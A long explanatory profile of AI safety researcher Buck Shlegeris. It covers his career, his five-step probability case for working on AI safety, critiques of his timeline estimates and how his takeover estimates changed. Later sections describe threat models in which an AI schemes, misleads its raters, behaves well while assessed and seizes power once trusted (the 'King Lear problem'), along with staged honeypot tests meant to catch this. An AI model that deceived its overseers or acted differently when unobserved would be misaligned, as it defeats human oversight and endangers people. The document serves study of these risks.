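# Buck Shlegeris on AI risk strategy, timelines and the odds of catastrophe

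## Who Shlegeris is and what he believed in 2019

Buck Shlegeris is an AI safety researcher and the chief executive of Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works mainly on reducing the risk that AI systems seize control from humans. He previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older Berkeley nonprofit whose staff have written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. He is part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Much of his public reasoning about AI addresses whether someone who wants to do good should work on AI risk or on another problem.

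Shlegeris described his move from software to AI safety in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a public question session in November 2019. In 2017 he was the first engineer at Triplebyte, a technical hiring company, and was "earning to give", or working a well-paid job in order to donate. He quit, studied machine learning, and volunteered for MIRI as a technical interviewer. He then spent a month on trial at OpenAI under Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose arguments strongly influenced him. OpenAI suggested that he learn more machine learning and reapply, but he took a job that MIRI had already offered him. He began recruiting for MIRI in late 2017.

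In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a four-hour conversation recorded in 2025, Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt say Redwood started in mid-2021 with six or seven staff and a plan to double the technical team every six months. Shlegeris now calls that plan foolish. Redwood grew to about 20 people, including interns, then shrank to four full-time staff by the time it wrote its first paper on "AI control" (keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are trying to) in 2023. It shrank further, to just Shlegeris and Greenblatt, before growing back to 12. Shlegeris was at first its chief technology officer and later became chief executive. His personal page lists the earlier title, along with a second role as a fund manager at the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund.

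Most of what he has published is informal: posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong (a discussion site where much of the AI safety debate takes place), essays on Redwood's blog and his own site, talks, and interviews. When a reader complained in 2019 that his posts about changing his mind gave the new conclusion without the reasons, Shlegeris agreed that this was annoying and said that writing up the arguments felt hard and slow. So he has published detailed arguments for some of his positions, while others are closer to reports of what he thinks.

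Shlegeris uses *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, to mean a computer system that can do all the kinds of intellectual work humans do. *Timelines* are estimates of when AGI will arrive, and *takeoff* is the transition from AI of modest importance to AI that dominates the economy and research. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend; a misaligned system pursues something else. In an *AI takeover*, misaligned systems seize control from humans. *Scheming* means an AI behaves well under observation while secretly pursuing its own goals. In 2019 Shlegeris called much the same worry "deceptive misalignment".

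### When he would stop working on AI safety

*EA Forum AMA* (Bensinger, 2019) announced the question session on 15 November, four days before it took place. Shlegeris was then spending about half his time on technical research, most of it unpublished under MIRI's policy, and the other half on recruitment and outreach. He interviewed engineers, helped run workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, and managed grants for people retraining in machine learning. In the session he spoke for himself, not for MIRI, and did not clear his answers with colleagues.

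One questioner wanted to know what evidence would persuade him that further work on AI safety was unnecessary. Shlegeris replaced this with a question he found easier to answer, namely what would persuade him that such work was of low value compared to other things, and warned that his coworkers would disagree with much of the answer. He named these situations:

- Someone has already built superintelligence, so the problem is moot.
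- Researchers have clear plans for aligning even superintelligent AI, and the plans need no further work to make them cheap or easy for leading projects to adopt.
- Humans no longer have a comparative advantage at safety research, because AI systems or emulated human brains do it better.
- The world is going to do enough alignment research without people like him. Alignment might turn out to be easy, or companies might have to solve it anyway in order to improve their products. The world might be more reasonable than he thought. Or misaligned systems might do visible but limited damage early on, giving plenty of warning.
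- Something else transforms the world before AGI can: brain emulation, another existential risk, or a catastrophe large enough to change the structure of society.

He also acknowledged that even if alignment research was as important as he thought, something else might be more important, such as s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) or coordination between AI developers.

He found the second item the hardest. He struggled to imagine being convinced, on his own judgment, that alignment was solved, just as it is hard to imagine being convinced that an operating system is secure. He could imagine an elegant theory of intelligence that would convince him. Without one, he would defer to others and stop if Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Christiano, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, all thought the problem was solved. Those four disagreed about a lot, so their agreement would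 have been strong evidence, though he conceded that he had picked people he knew.

Shlegeris wrote that he would probably not be working on AI safety if he put the chance of AGI within 50 years below 30%. A reader found this surprising. Shlegeris explained that he expected the world to change radically over the next hundred years for one reason or another, and wanted to work on "the radical change that's going to matter first". He did not mean that a 25% chance of AGI was too small to bother with.

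If the chance of AGI is the same every year, a 30% chance over 50 years works out to about 0.7% a year, or 51% over a century. So a person exactly at the 30% threshold could still think AGI about as likely as not within a hundred years, and would leave because a rival technology was likely to arrive sooner. The threshold therefore depends on which other technologies a person expects, and when. On this argument, someone who expects no rival technology has no reason to leave at 30% or even at 15%, while someone who expects brain emulation in twenty years might leave at 50%.

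The surprised reader disagreed with him on this point. To that reader, only bioengineering and nanotechnology seemed capable of radical change within the century, and both would probably advance slowly without heavy help from AI. Shlegeris agreed that this probably explained why their views differed. He added brain emulation to the list and guessed that they disagreed about the pace of bioengineering and perhaps nanotechnology. Neither gave evidence about how fast these technologies would advance, so the disagreement remained unresolved.

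The argument also has a gap, because the first big change to arrive may not be the one where an extra researcher does the most good. A later problem that nobody is preparing for could be the better choice, particularly if the preparation takes decades. Shlegeris didn't address this in the session, nor did he explain how he reached the 30%, which seems to be a considered gut estimate. He did apply the reasoning to other people, saying he sympathised with a talented acquaintance who had turned down the chance to work at MIRI partly because AGI within 30 years seemed improbable.

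He also had doubts about the premise. His list of things he might not have considered enough included the possibility that he had "some bias towards sensationalism" and that the world of 2119 would look much like that of 2019, though he expected this doubt to pass within the week.

In 2019, Shlegeris was not sure whether he would bet for or against misaligned AGI causing human extinction within 100 years, which suggests he put the probability near one half. Since that could happen only if AGI arrived within those 100 years, he must have thought its arrival by then more likely than not, and probably a good deal more likely. But he was wary of treating alignment as a problem that one either solves or fails to solve, the way a rocket either reaches the moon or doesn't. He thought it might be better to ask what share of the resources that AI systems control ends up serving human purposes.

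### Slow or fast takeoff

Shlegeris said he didn't know whether takeoff would be continuous or discontinuous and felt "very confused" about it. His toy mathematical models of AI progress, which he called fake, mostly came out continuous. The research group AI Impacts had pushed him the same way by cataloguing technologies whose efficiency had improved without sudden jumps. But he also had a sense that something has to "click" before a system becomes smart in some important way. He found Christiano's arguments for a slow takeoff persuasive when he talked to Christiano, and the arguments for a fast one somewhat persuasive when he talked to colleagues at MIRI.

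Of these, the historical catalogue is the only evidence that doesn't depend on his intuitions or on the people he happened to be talking to, and it is relevant to AI only if AI resembles the technologies in it. The answer does not imply a probability.

Shlegeris took a fast or "hard" takeoff to mean that AI systems suddenly control far more resources. He also passed on a definition of Christiano's, under which the world economy doubles within a single year before it has ever doubled within four. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3%, roughly the recent norm, doubling takes 23 years. A "slow" takeoff in this sense would still be faster than any economic growth on record. It is slow only in that a few years of extraordinary growth come before the most extreme year.

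Those few years matter for strategy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that in a fast takeoff, whoever has the first transformative AI controls the whole process and can do everything right without lobbying anyone, so getting the technical details right in advance matters most. The slower the takeoff, the more useful it is to build influence over governments and companies. The essay also gives Yudkowsky's answer to the historical argument. He says progress can look gradual afterwards, once people know which quantity to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. If he is right, a list of smooth curves is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone chose the curves in hindsight.

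When asked about the two stories of AI catastrophe in Christiano's post *What Failure Looks Like*, Shlegeris called them a reasonable description of what he expected to go wrong if takeoff was slow. He added that his agreement wasn't much independent evidence, because most of his picture of a slow takeoff came from talking to Christiano.

The questioner objected that human civilisation ends quite abruptly in the second story, which sounds like a fast takeoff. Shlegeris replied with an analogy to a country whose military wants to overthrow the president. The military gains a little power every day until the officers judge that they have enough and act. The president then loses control overnight, even though the military's power grew smoothly. The analogy shows that a sudden loss of control is compatible with gradual growth in what AI systems can do, but not that it is likely. It also assumes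 that the officers share an aim and can keep it hidden. Whether this would be true of AI systems is much of what is in dispute.

### Rival pictures of the problem, and two gambles

Shlegeris opened the session by asking how anyone should work in a field where at least half the experts will think their research direction is misguided. He later said that people working on alignment had "radically different pictures" of how AI would develop, what the alignment problem was, and what a solution might look like. He guessed that the cause was partly social. Groups had concluded that they were unlikely to convince one another and now worked separately, and several held beliefs based on arguments they were reluctant to share. He found this "kind of concerning" but thought some fracturing might be healthy, with each group developing its ideas for five years and then comparing notes. One commenter thought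 this was too gloomy, saying that MIRI's leaders and Christiano had spent more than 25 hours, perhaps more than 100, arguing over their differences and could state each other's positions fairly well.

Two of Shlegeris's own answers reflect the disagreement and are hard to reconcile. In one, he treated alignment as a set of parts that researchers could work on separately. Developers could restrict which training techniques they use, push models towards transparency, study their internals, and search for inputs that make them misbehave; the stronger one of these was, the weaker the others could be. He thought some combination might prevent deceptive misalignment if the tools for reading a model's internals became powerful enough. In the other answer, explaining the motivation for MIRI's research, he wrote that systems built by ordinary machine learning would be uninterpretable, that their goals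 would drift as they improved themselves, and that transparency and adversarial training could not fix this. He wrote that the only hope was for developers to understand much more clearly what they were building. He said he was speaking for himself in both answers, though the second may have been his rendering of MIRI's case and the first closer to his working view. A reader also noted that in the second answer Shlegeris argued against the usual approach, and that to argue for MIRI's he would have to explain why it could work.

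Shlegeris said he had tried to judge MIRI's research by reading what was online, and had done "a pretty bad job". He joined without a strong view of his own on why the work made sense. Soares had impressed him on computer science and physics, Yudkowsky's writing seemed very smart, and Shlegeris's skills in functional programming and recruiting suited MIRI better than other organisations.

Asked what he might look back on from 2040 as his big mistake, Shlegeris named two gambles. One was that alignment might be really important within the next couple of decades, and the other was working on MIRI's approaches instead of someone else's. He expected to feel like an idiot if either failed, but thought both were reasonable given what he knew. He went back and forth on the second, sometimes telling himself that he was useful at MIRI and should stop worrying, and sometimes that he should spend more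 time checking whether the research was any good. MIRI's secrecy made checking harder. He accepted that MIRI was raising the chance that it was completely on the wrong track by engaging less with critics, but he thought the risk was worth taking.

The second gamble did not pay off as he had hoped. In a 2025 conversation with Greenblatt about the state of the field when Redwood began, Shlegeris briefly described MIRI's main technical research, which he had worked on himself, as something MIRI had "kind of given up on". Redwood nevertheless started out with much of MIRI's attitude, looking for safety methods that would still hold for wildly superhuman AI. He has since dropped that aim and now focuses on AI systems just capable enough to automate AI research. He is unsure whether the earlier aim was a mistake, since AGI looked further away at the time.

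## The five-step case for working on AI safety

In January 2020, two months after the question session, Shlegeris gave a talk to Stanford's effective altruism club about why he worked on AI safety. He published an edited transcript as *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020). A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's conclusion or decision.

When he was about fifteen, Shlegeris was convinced that some people should work on aligning AI because powerful AI would transform the world and nobody knew how to align it. He now thought this looser argument left out too much, including timing. If AI were 500 years away and whole-brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running it on a computer) were 20 years away, he thought nobody should be working on AI safety. So he wrote down every step he needed, including those he could barely justify, and gave each a probability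 assuming the earlier steps held.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| AGI would be a big deal | 95% | 95% |
| It is plausibly soon, and the next big deal | 60% | 57% |
| Thinking ahead about it can do good | 70% | 40% |
| People will use good alignment solutions | 70% | 28% |
| His own research is the right kind | 50% | 14% |

In a note added after the talk, he wrote that 14% was somewhat lower than his intuitive enthusiasm for his work would suggest. He also expected that within a year he would think much of what he had said was dumb.

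### Step 1: AGI would be a big deal

Shlegeris used "big deal" to mean something so disruptive that concrete plans for the time after it are pointless, as they would be if aliens were going to invade in a year. He restricted the claim to a world much like the present one. AGI would matter less in a world that already had brain emulations. He gave 95% because he didn't allow himself anything higher after one bad error.

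His main reservation was about the price of running an AGI for long enough to do what a person does in an hour. He put the highest human wage at around $500,000 an hour and thought AGI at that price would hardly change the world. At roughly $100 an hour, the cost of a trained knowledge worker in a rich country, he thought "life gets pretty interesting". He expected things to be really wild at $10 an hour and absurd at $1.

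Shlegeris imagined an AGI that costs $10,000 an hour at first and halves in price every 18 months. It would take about ten years to reach $100, 15 to reach $10 and 20 to reach $1. He guessed that the price would really fall much faster, from far too expensive to very cheap within a couple of years or less. He cited a private estimate from people he trusted that renting as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $6 an hour, though he called this a very uncertain guess. If it was roughly right, running costs were not what was preventing AGI in 2020, and he expected training to account for most of the expense.

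A guest objected that people might run AGI even at a loss, just as governments spend money on quantum computers that do nothing useful yet. Shlegeris answered that a hugely expensive AGI wouldn't be very dangerous, because nobody could run it long enough for anything bad to happen.

A reader of the transcript noticed a mismatch between this step and the later ones. According to the price argument, AGI becomes important once it is cheap and widespread, while the case for safety research is mostly about the first AGI anyone builds. The reader guessed that step 1 is only a reason to put AGI ahead of other causes and has no bearing on how severe the threat is. That seems right. None of the five steps includes a probability that AGI goes badly if nobody does safety research, although part of that question comes up in step 3.

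### Step 2: AGI is plausibly soon, and the next big deal

Shlegeris used "soon" to mean within 50 years because he thought it very hard to do research that improves the outcome of a single event further off than that. (In November he had said he would probably leave the field if he put the chance of AGI within 50 years below 30%.) He added in the comments that many safety researchers hope to have an impact by building a strong research community, which could still matter after 50 years.

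He started his estimate of the chance with Laplace's law of succession, an 18th-century rule for predicting an event from how often it has happened so far. In his version, God draws a ball from an urn every year that people try to build AGI. A white ball means AGI and a black one means another year without it. Nobody knows the share of white balls, so every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start.

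If the share of white balls is θ, the chance of n black balls in a row is (1 − θ)^n. The average of this over every possible θ is 1/(n + 1). Likewise, the chance of n + k black balls in a row is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that k more years fail after n have failed, which is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). The chance of at least one success in those k years is therefore k/(n + k + 1).

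Shlegeris counted about 60 years of attempts to build AGI. The chance of AGI in the next year is then 1/62, and the chance within 50 years is 50/111, or 45%, though he said "around 40%" in the talk. Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the usual starting date for the field, gives a 50-year chance of 43%.

One guest complained that using a year as the unit was arbitrary. Shlegeris replied that with shorter steps each draw is less likely to succeed, but there are more draws. After 60 years these effects nearly cancel out, and monthly draws also give 45%. His reply fails badly for the field's early years, however. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) calculated that the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI in the field's first ten years with yearly draws, and 99% with monthly ones. Sevilla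 and Erdil (2022) proposed a correction for the naive use of the rule over time in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*.

The larger problem is the starting assumption that every share of white balls is equally likely. It implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, and ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Davidson argued that this early optimism inflates every later estimate, and preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central value. With 64 failed years, Davidson's version of the rule gives about a 12% chance of AGI in the next 50 years if the first-year chance is 1 in 300, and 23% if it is 1 in 100. These are starting points, since Davidson's method deliberately ignores evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI.

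A commenter on the transcript had made much the same objection a year earlier. The commenter argued that the decision depends on whether the chance of AGI is substantial or negligible, say below 0.1%, and that a rule starting at 50% assumes it is substantial before any evidence comes in. The commenter also invented a new demon that nobody had tried to summon before that year. After one failed attempt, Laplace's law gives a 96% chance of summoning it within 50 years. But people have been trying to summon demons for some 5,000 years, so the same law gives only a 1% chance of summoning any demon at all. This is absurd, since summoning the new demon would count as summoning a demon.

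Shlegeris had already heard a version of this at Stanford, where a guest told him that he could get any answer he liked by choosing the right prior (starting beliefs). Shlegeris replied that people who use Laplace's law still seem to be less wrong in practice. This is a reasonable defence of using the law to check wild predictions, but it is weak support for the figure of 45%.

The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Under Laplace's law, the chance of success reaches one half after about as many new attempts as there have been failures. If each calendar year is an attempt, this takes about 60 years. Suppose instead that each researcher-year is an attempt, and that the field doubles in size every ten years. The next ten years then contain about as many researcher-years as all the years before, so the chance reaches one half in ten years. Shlegeris got "10 years or less" this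 way. Davidson found that the same switch raises the Laplace estimate of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%. But it makes the starting assumption even stranger, because the first researcher then has a 50% chance of success in the first year of work. With Davidson's more modest starting odds, and counting percentage growth in total researcher-years, the estimate rises only from 4% to 8%.

Shlegeris was most convinced by the argument that AGI may need decent machine learning plus a lot of smart people who decide at 18 to go into the field. He thought there were probably ten times as many such people as a decade earlier. He applied Laplace's law to their numbers and ended up "~70% confident" of AGI within 50 years.

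The 70% does not follow directly from that calculation. If recruitment had always grown tenfold per decade and then stopped growing in 2020, the next 50 years would still bring in more than eleven times as many recruits as the field had ever had, and the rule would give about 92%. Shlegeris must therefore have lowered the result considerably, but he did not explain by how much or why. The 70% is best read as a judgment, which he raised from an initial 40% or so to account for the field's growth.

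Step 2 also requires AGI to come before any other big deal. If the 60% is the chance that AGI arrives within 50 years and comes first, and the chance that it arrives in that period at all is 70%, Shlegeris thought an AGI arriving by then was about 86% likely to come first. He considered biological risks the most likely to come before AGI, followed by stable dystopias, nuclear or great-power war, and brain emulation, with climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroids lower. He expected AI first mainly because many people are employed to build powerful machine learning systems, while very few smart people devote their lives to killing everyone with synthetic biology.

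When asked about nuclear war, he appealed to Laplace's law again, saying the world had had nuclear weapons for 80 years. The rule gives under a 4% chance of nuclear war in the next three years, which counts against someone who predicts 50%. But over 50 years it gives 38%, not far below the 45% for AGI. So Laplace's law does little to show that AGI will come first, and the argument depends on how many people are trying to build it.

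One reader doubted that an earlier big deal would make safety research pointless. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* tries to work out what a society of brain emulations would be like, so people can make some informed plans for after a transformation, though with more uncertainty.

### Step 3: thinking ahead can do good

Shlegeris called this claim "actually kind of sketchy" and thought people did not push back on it enough. He began with the case against it, comparing it to a warning that most designs for a spaceship to Mars don't carry enough food, so people should start working on this now. He thought that argument was stupid, because the spaceship's builders don't want anyone to starve and will pack enough food. He considered this a good default reply to predictions of disaster, so anyone who thinks AI safety is important has to explain why AI is different.

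A commenter suggested three features that make the food problem solve itself: the incentives all favour solving it, it is obvious to anyone who faces it, and people notice it while they can still fix it. Shlegeris applied them to AI. Hardly anyone wants to kill everyone, and misaligned systems are less useful to their owners, though companies may have strong incentives to deploy recklessly. If progress is gradual and weaker systems do limited damage first, the problem might be fairly obvious, and people could still put more effort into aligning later, stronger systems. So his answer depends heavily on takeoff speed, which he had been very unsure about in November.

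The discussion continued on LessWrong in *What do you make of AGI unaligned spaceships not enough food*, a question posted that February. The questioner pointed out that even if alignment is harder to check than food supplies, builders could spend more on checking or wait until it got cheaper. One answer was that even very thorough tests can miss a failure if the real world differs from the test environment, and that somebody will eventually deploy an unsafe system if making it safe costs too much. Another was that everyone knows how to measure food, and a small design error changes the amount only slightly, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of alignment or knows how much error is tolerable. This last point seems the most important, since builders who want to be safe still need to know when they have succeeded.

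Shlegeris also admitted that he couldn't name anyone who had usefully solved a technical problem 20 years before it came up. The closest example was cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers, and he suspected its inventors just liked the puzzles.

His first argument on the other side was that researchers can work on simplified versions of the problem. One example was an infinitely fast computer on a USB drive. Shlegeris did not know how to use it to develop a drug for a particular disease, and wasn't quite sure how to make a million dollars on the stock market with it safely. Yet he argued that doing these things must be easier than aligning a machine learning system, because the computer can run any machine learning algorithm and any other program too. If researchers solve the easier version, part of the solution may carry over, and if they can't, that is also worth knowing. He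 made the same argument about an idealised neural network that learns perfectly from whatever data it receives.

Any method for aligning real systems would also work on the magic computer, so aligning the magic computer can't be the harder problem. But this doesn't show that starting with the magic computer is the fastest way to align real systems. Working on real systems might lead researchers to a method they would never have found by thinking about infinite computers.

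His second argument came from computer security. He said people at MIRI often made it, and it gave him most of his confidence. If an operating system has to control a satellite full of nuclear weapons for 40 years without any security bugs, some early decisions about how to write the software make it drastically easier or harder to prove it secure. Engineers who think about security only at the end will do much worse than those who understood it before they began.

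One commenter disputed both arguments, saying that safety engineering usually depends on small details of a system, which are hard to know without the design and which simplified problems leave out. The commenter thought that most predictions made in 2010 about the AI of 2020 would have been of little use for aligning it. The commenter also knew of no real system that had needed extensive abstract reasoning in advance to make it safe. Even in computer security, the mathematics could probably have developed alongside the computers, and most break-ins don't result from conceptual mistakes.

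Shlegeris had touched on this at Stanford when a student asked whether safety researchers need to follow current machine learning. He thought a safety method should never rely on particular facts about how machine learning works, because those facts might stop being true as systems get smarter. He still valued current systems as examples that could expose a bad theory. The disagreement is therefore about whether general principles can make very capable systems safe whatever their design. If so, researchers can look for those principles early, but if safety is mostly a matter of details, early work loses much of its value.

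Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, summarised this step as the claim that people can and need to think ahead. Shlegeris objected that he had said only that they can, and that doing so might be valuable even if others would try to work things out later. Shah had added "need to" because early work does no good if the problem would be solved anyway. Shlegeris's version is easier to defend, but it doesn't establish how much difference early work makes.

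### Step 4: people will use good solutions

A working solution only helps if developers adopt it. Whether they do depends partly on the "alignment tax", the extra money or time an aligned system takes, or the performance it gives up, compared with an unaligned one. Shlegeris thought that if an aligned AGI cost only 10% more, and a person could understand in a day why it was aligned, developers would more likely than not use it. He based this on conversations with people at DeepMind and OpenAI, who said they wanted their AI to be aligned because they didn't want to kill everyone, and he believed them.

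A student replied that almost any software company will also say it cares about security and then neglect it. Shlegeris agreed: "And that's how we might all die." He was optimistic only if the solution was cheap and easy. He was much more worried about a world in which a subtly unaligned AGI costs $10 billion and an aligned one $100 billion, with both prices halving every year. He thought an even worse case was likely, in which the aligned system would take about three years longer to build. He doubted that the more careful developers would have a lead that long.

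All these cases depend on whether careful developers have enough lead time. If prices halve every year, a system that costs ten times as much reaches any given price 3.3 years later, so the $100 billion case amounts to a delay of about three years. A 10% tax delays a system by only seven weeks. Careful developers might well be seven weeks ahead of their rivals, but a three-year lead is much harder to get. The 70% for this step therefore depends on the size of the tax, which Shlegeris expected to be large. He later became more doubtful about how much effort companies would make.

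Another reader thought the student's security example was strong evidence against this step, and was especially worried about subtle problems. Companies would probably solve obvious problems without help, so safety research adds most when the danger is hard to see. But hard-to-see dangers also sound speculative to a company deciding whether to pay for a solution. If this is right, the research that does best on step 3 tends to do worst on step 4.

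Shlegeris said in this step that "goodish people" might use the solutions, which raises the question of who ends up in control. He guessed that if most American billionaires were given enough money to rule the world, there was at least a 70% chance that things would go really well. A student thought this was far too generous to the very rich. Shlegeris himself worried about farm animals, because better technology had let people harm far more of them, though he thought most people would choose not to torture animals if they were rich enough. He also thought society would eventually have to make it impossible for anyone to kill everyone, perhaps by licensing large clusters of AI chips the way governments control plutonium. He didn't want to depend on politicians understanding why this was necessary.

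### Step 5: his own research is the right kind

Shlegeris said the least about the step with the lowest probability, partly because of MIRI's secrecy. He mostly relied on Soares's judgment instead of his own when choosing technical projects.

When Shlegeris was choosing between MIRI and working with Christiano, he asked Christiano how much worse his work would be at MIRI, and Christiano said four times. He chose MIRI anyway, reasoning that Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano were all much smarter than he was, and that two of the three were at MIRI. This is weak evidence in MIRI's favour, because Yudkowsky and Soares worked together and had presumably influenced each other. By 2020 he had moved towards Christiano's views in many ways, and he stayed at MIRI mainly because his skills suited its work. Given this, 50% for this step looks generous.

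### What the 14% measures

One reader found 14% surprisingly high and put the chance that any particular person's safety work leads to a good outcome below 1%, but thought the work was still worth doing because so much was at stake. Another asked, "14% chance of what?" The figure could be the chance that Shlegeris's work visibly saves the world, or the chance that he would make the same career choice again if he knew how everything had turned out. The second could easily be much higher than the first, and confusing the two may explain why the estimates differed so much.

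The figure also mixes different kinds of quantity. Shlegeris said that step 3 was naturally a weighting for how much less useful research is now than it would be close to AGI. He thought many safety researchers would say that research in the year of AGI is five or ten times as valuable as research now. Replacing the 70% for this step with 10% would reduce the product to 2%. Whatever numbers are used, the product alone can't settle whether someone should work on AI safety, because that also depends on how much good the work would do if it succeeded and what else the person could do.

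Shah questioned whether all five steps were necessary. He agreed that the first two were cruxes but said the other three weren't for him, because safety research can do good without solving the technical problem. It can train people to find solutions later, when there is more evidence about what powerful AI looks like. It can also give safety researchers credibility with the people who build AI and help show which systems are too risky to build. Shlegeris's estimates for the first two steps alone combine to 57%. Shlegeris replied that he also found these routes plausible and important, which may be part of why 14% felt too low to him.

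But the other routes have their own conditions. Training researchers mostly helps if they later solve something and developers use the solution, so it still depends on steps much like 3 and 4. Early work can also do harm. A student at Stanford warned that a movement that starts too soon and fizzles out could make it harder to start one when it matters. Shlegeris took this seriously, and said some people thought MIRI had already done this kind of damage by "being crazy on the internet for a long time" and putting respected machine learning researchers off the subject.

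## How his timelines and takeover estimates changed

Shlegeris has given several numerical estimates of the danger from AI since 2019. He was estimating different things, so the figures, which go from about 50% to 10–20% and then to 35%, can't be compared directly.

| When | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Misaligned AGI causes human extinction | 100 years | None | Unsure which way he would bet |
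| 2020 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | None given | None | 50% |
| 2023 | AI takeover | AI deployed within ten years | Labs follow the kind of plan he described | 10–20% |
| 2025 | AI takeover | None given | None | 35% |
| 2026 | AI takeover | Next ten years | None | 35% |

The term "existential catastrophe" usually covers extinction and any permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, so it does not mean quite the same thing as "takeover."

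### Even odds in 2020

Shlegeris and Rohin Shah were guests on a podcast released in April 2020 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. When the host asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, Shah said 5% and Shlegeris said 50%.

Shlegeris and Shah were closer on timelines. Shlegeris said he didn't know his overall timelines, but he gave "something around 50%" to AI in the next 10 or 20 years, which put his median at around 2040. Shah's was 2050. In January Shlegeris had been about 70% confident of AGI within 50 years. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, a 50% chance within 20 years would imply an 82% chance within 50. So either he had become more confident since January, or he thought AGI would probably take much longer if it hadn't arrived by 2040. He held both figures loosely, so the difference may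 mean nothing.

The tenfold gap between their risk estimates is more informative, because Shlegeris and Shah tried to find its source. Shlegeris thought a fast takeoff was more likely than Shah did, though he still put about 70% on a gradual one. He gave a 30% chance that, by the time it mattered, researchers would have good alignment techniques that were cheap enough for anyone who wanted an aligned system to build one. Shah thought 30% was a bit high, so Shlegeris was, if anything, more optimistic about the technical problem.

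Shah and Shlegeris disagreed about what would happen without cheap techniques. Shah gave perhaps a 30% chance that the first thing anyone tried would work. Otherwise, he expected weaker systems to cause visible trouble, which would persuade almost everyone that the problem was real and lead to some global coordination. Shlegeris thought doom was very likely without cheap techniques, even in a gradual takeoff. If everything went well whenever cheap techniques existed, his 50% chance of catastrophe would have to come entirely from the other 70% of cases, which implies a chance of about 71% in those cases.

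He guessed that coordination, or the strength of individual incentives for alignment, was the main disagreement. Neither had much evidence. Shlegeris asked for an example of the world dealing well with a high-stakes problem, and Shah offered biotechnology. Shah later said in the comments that he didn't think biosecurity was as good as it should be, but he was impressed that decades of work on dangerous pathogens, including weapons programmes, had not produced a catastrophic accident. He conceded that the pathogens might have been incapable of causing one, and said he would change his view if COVID turned out to have escaped from a laboratory.

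Shah also put great weight on being able to test safety techniques on weaker systems, but Shlegeris doubted that such tests would show much. He thought some problems occur in an AI as capable as a human but not in one as capable as a dog, and that results at the human level might not carry over to something like a thousand John von Neumanns. Five years later he was defending a position much closer to Shah's.

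### The 2023 talk and the 10–20%

At the end of the podcast, Shlegeris said he would love someone to write a year-by-year story of AI development, with world GDP figures, because he could write a consistent one only for a ridiculously fast takeoff. By early 2023 he had a definite picture of at least the dangerous part, which he described in a talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco.

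The talk is about an imaginary company called Magma, a name suggested by Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk. Magma will soon be able to deploy transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If it holds back, there is a large risk that somebody else's AI causes a catastrophe. If it uses its own AI as freely as possible, that AI may carry out a coup. Shlegeris called these "inaction risk" and "accident risk", and Magma has to trade one off against the other.

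Magma might want its AI to do alignment research, check other AI systems' plans for anything suspicious, help governments enforce limits on AI development, or fix the security holes in everyone's computers before a hostile system can exploit them. The AI could also compete for easy online work, so that a rogue AI would have trouble earning money to buy computers. If Magma's AI did enough of this, Magma would no longer need to worry much about other people's unaligned AI, but it would have to trust its own systems first.

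Shlegeris said he thought of his job as making a period of one or two years go well, starting when AI is not very important and ending when the economy is doubling "every month or something". He didn't expect AI to damage the world drastically before then, and he thought events afterwards would move too fast for him to help. He compared himself to an old person losing mental capacity who must already have found trustworthy caretakers. He admitted this was partly just a choice of what to focus on.

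The simplest way for Magma to build its AI is the way companies built chatbots in 2023. They trained a model on a huge amount of internet text, then used human ratings to train it further on the work people wanted. Shlegeris saw two ways this could lead to a takeover. The model might know things about the results of its actions that the raters don't, so training would reward it for misleading them. Or it might behave perfectly while people are assessing it and turn on them once it has power. The analyst Holden Karnofsky named this second problem the King Lear problem, after the king who gives his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him best.

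Shlegeris's improved plan addresses each problem in an obvious way. Raters use AI systems to help them judge the model's work, and developers stage situations in which the model believes it has a real chance to do something catastrophic. Lear could similarly have told his daughters that they were in charge and then watched them for a week before handing anything over. Shlegeris didn't claim that this was enough. He thought raters with AI help would know a lot about the consequences of a model's actions but definitely not everything, and he wasn't sure whether the remaining gap was big enough to kill people. He also accepted a complaint that the talk's title made the plan sound more widely agreed on than it was.

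In a note he wrote for the published transcript, Shlegeris estimated that there was "something like 10-20% chance" of an AI takeover if labs follow this kind of plan and deploy transformative AI within ten years. This isn't his overall probability of doom, because it assumes both the timeline and the precautions. He thought something even riskier was likely to happen.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that labs deploy transformative AI within ten years, and that they follow the plan 40% of the time, with a 15% risk of takeover, and do something worse the other 60%, with a 45% risk. Given deployment, the risk is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 45% = 33%, so the overall risk from AI deployed in those ten years is half that, or 16.5%. If labs followed the plan 90% of the time instead, the overall risk would fall to 9%, even though the risk under the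 plan would still be 15%.

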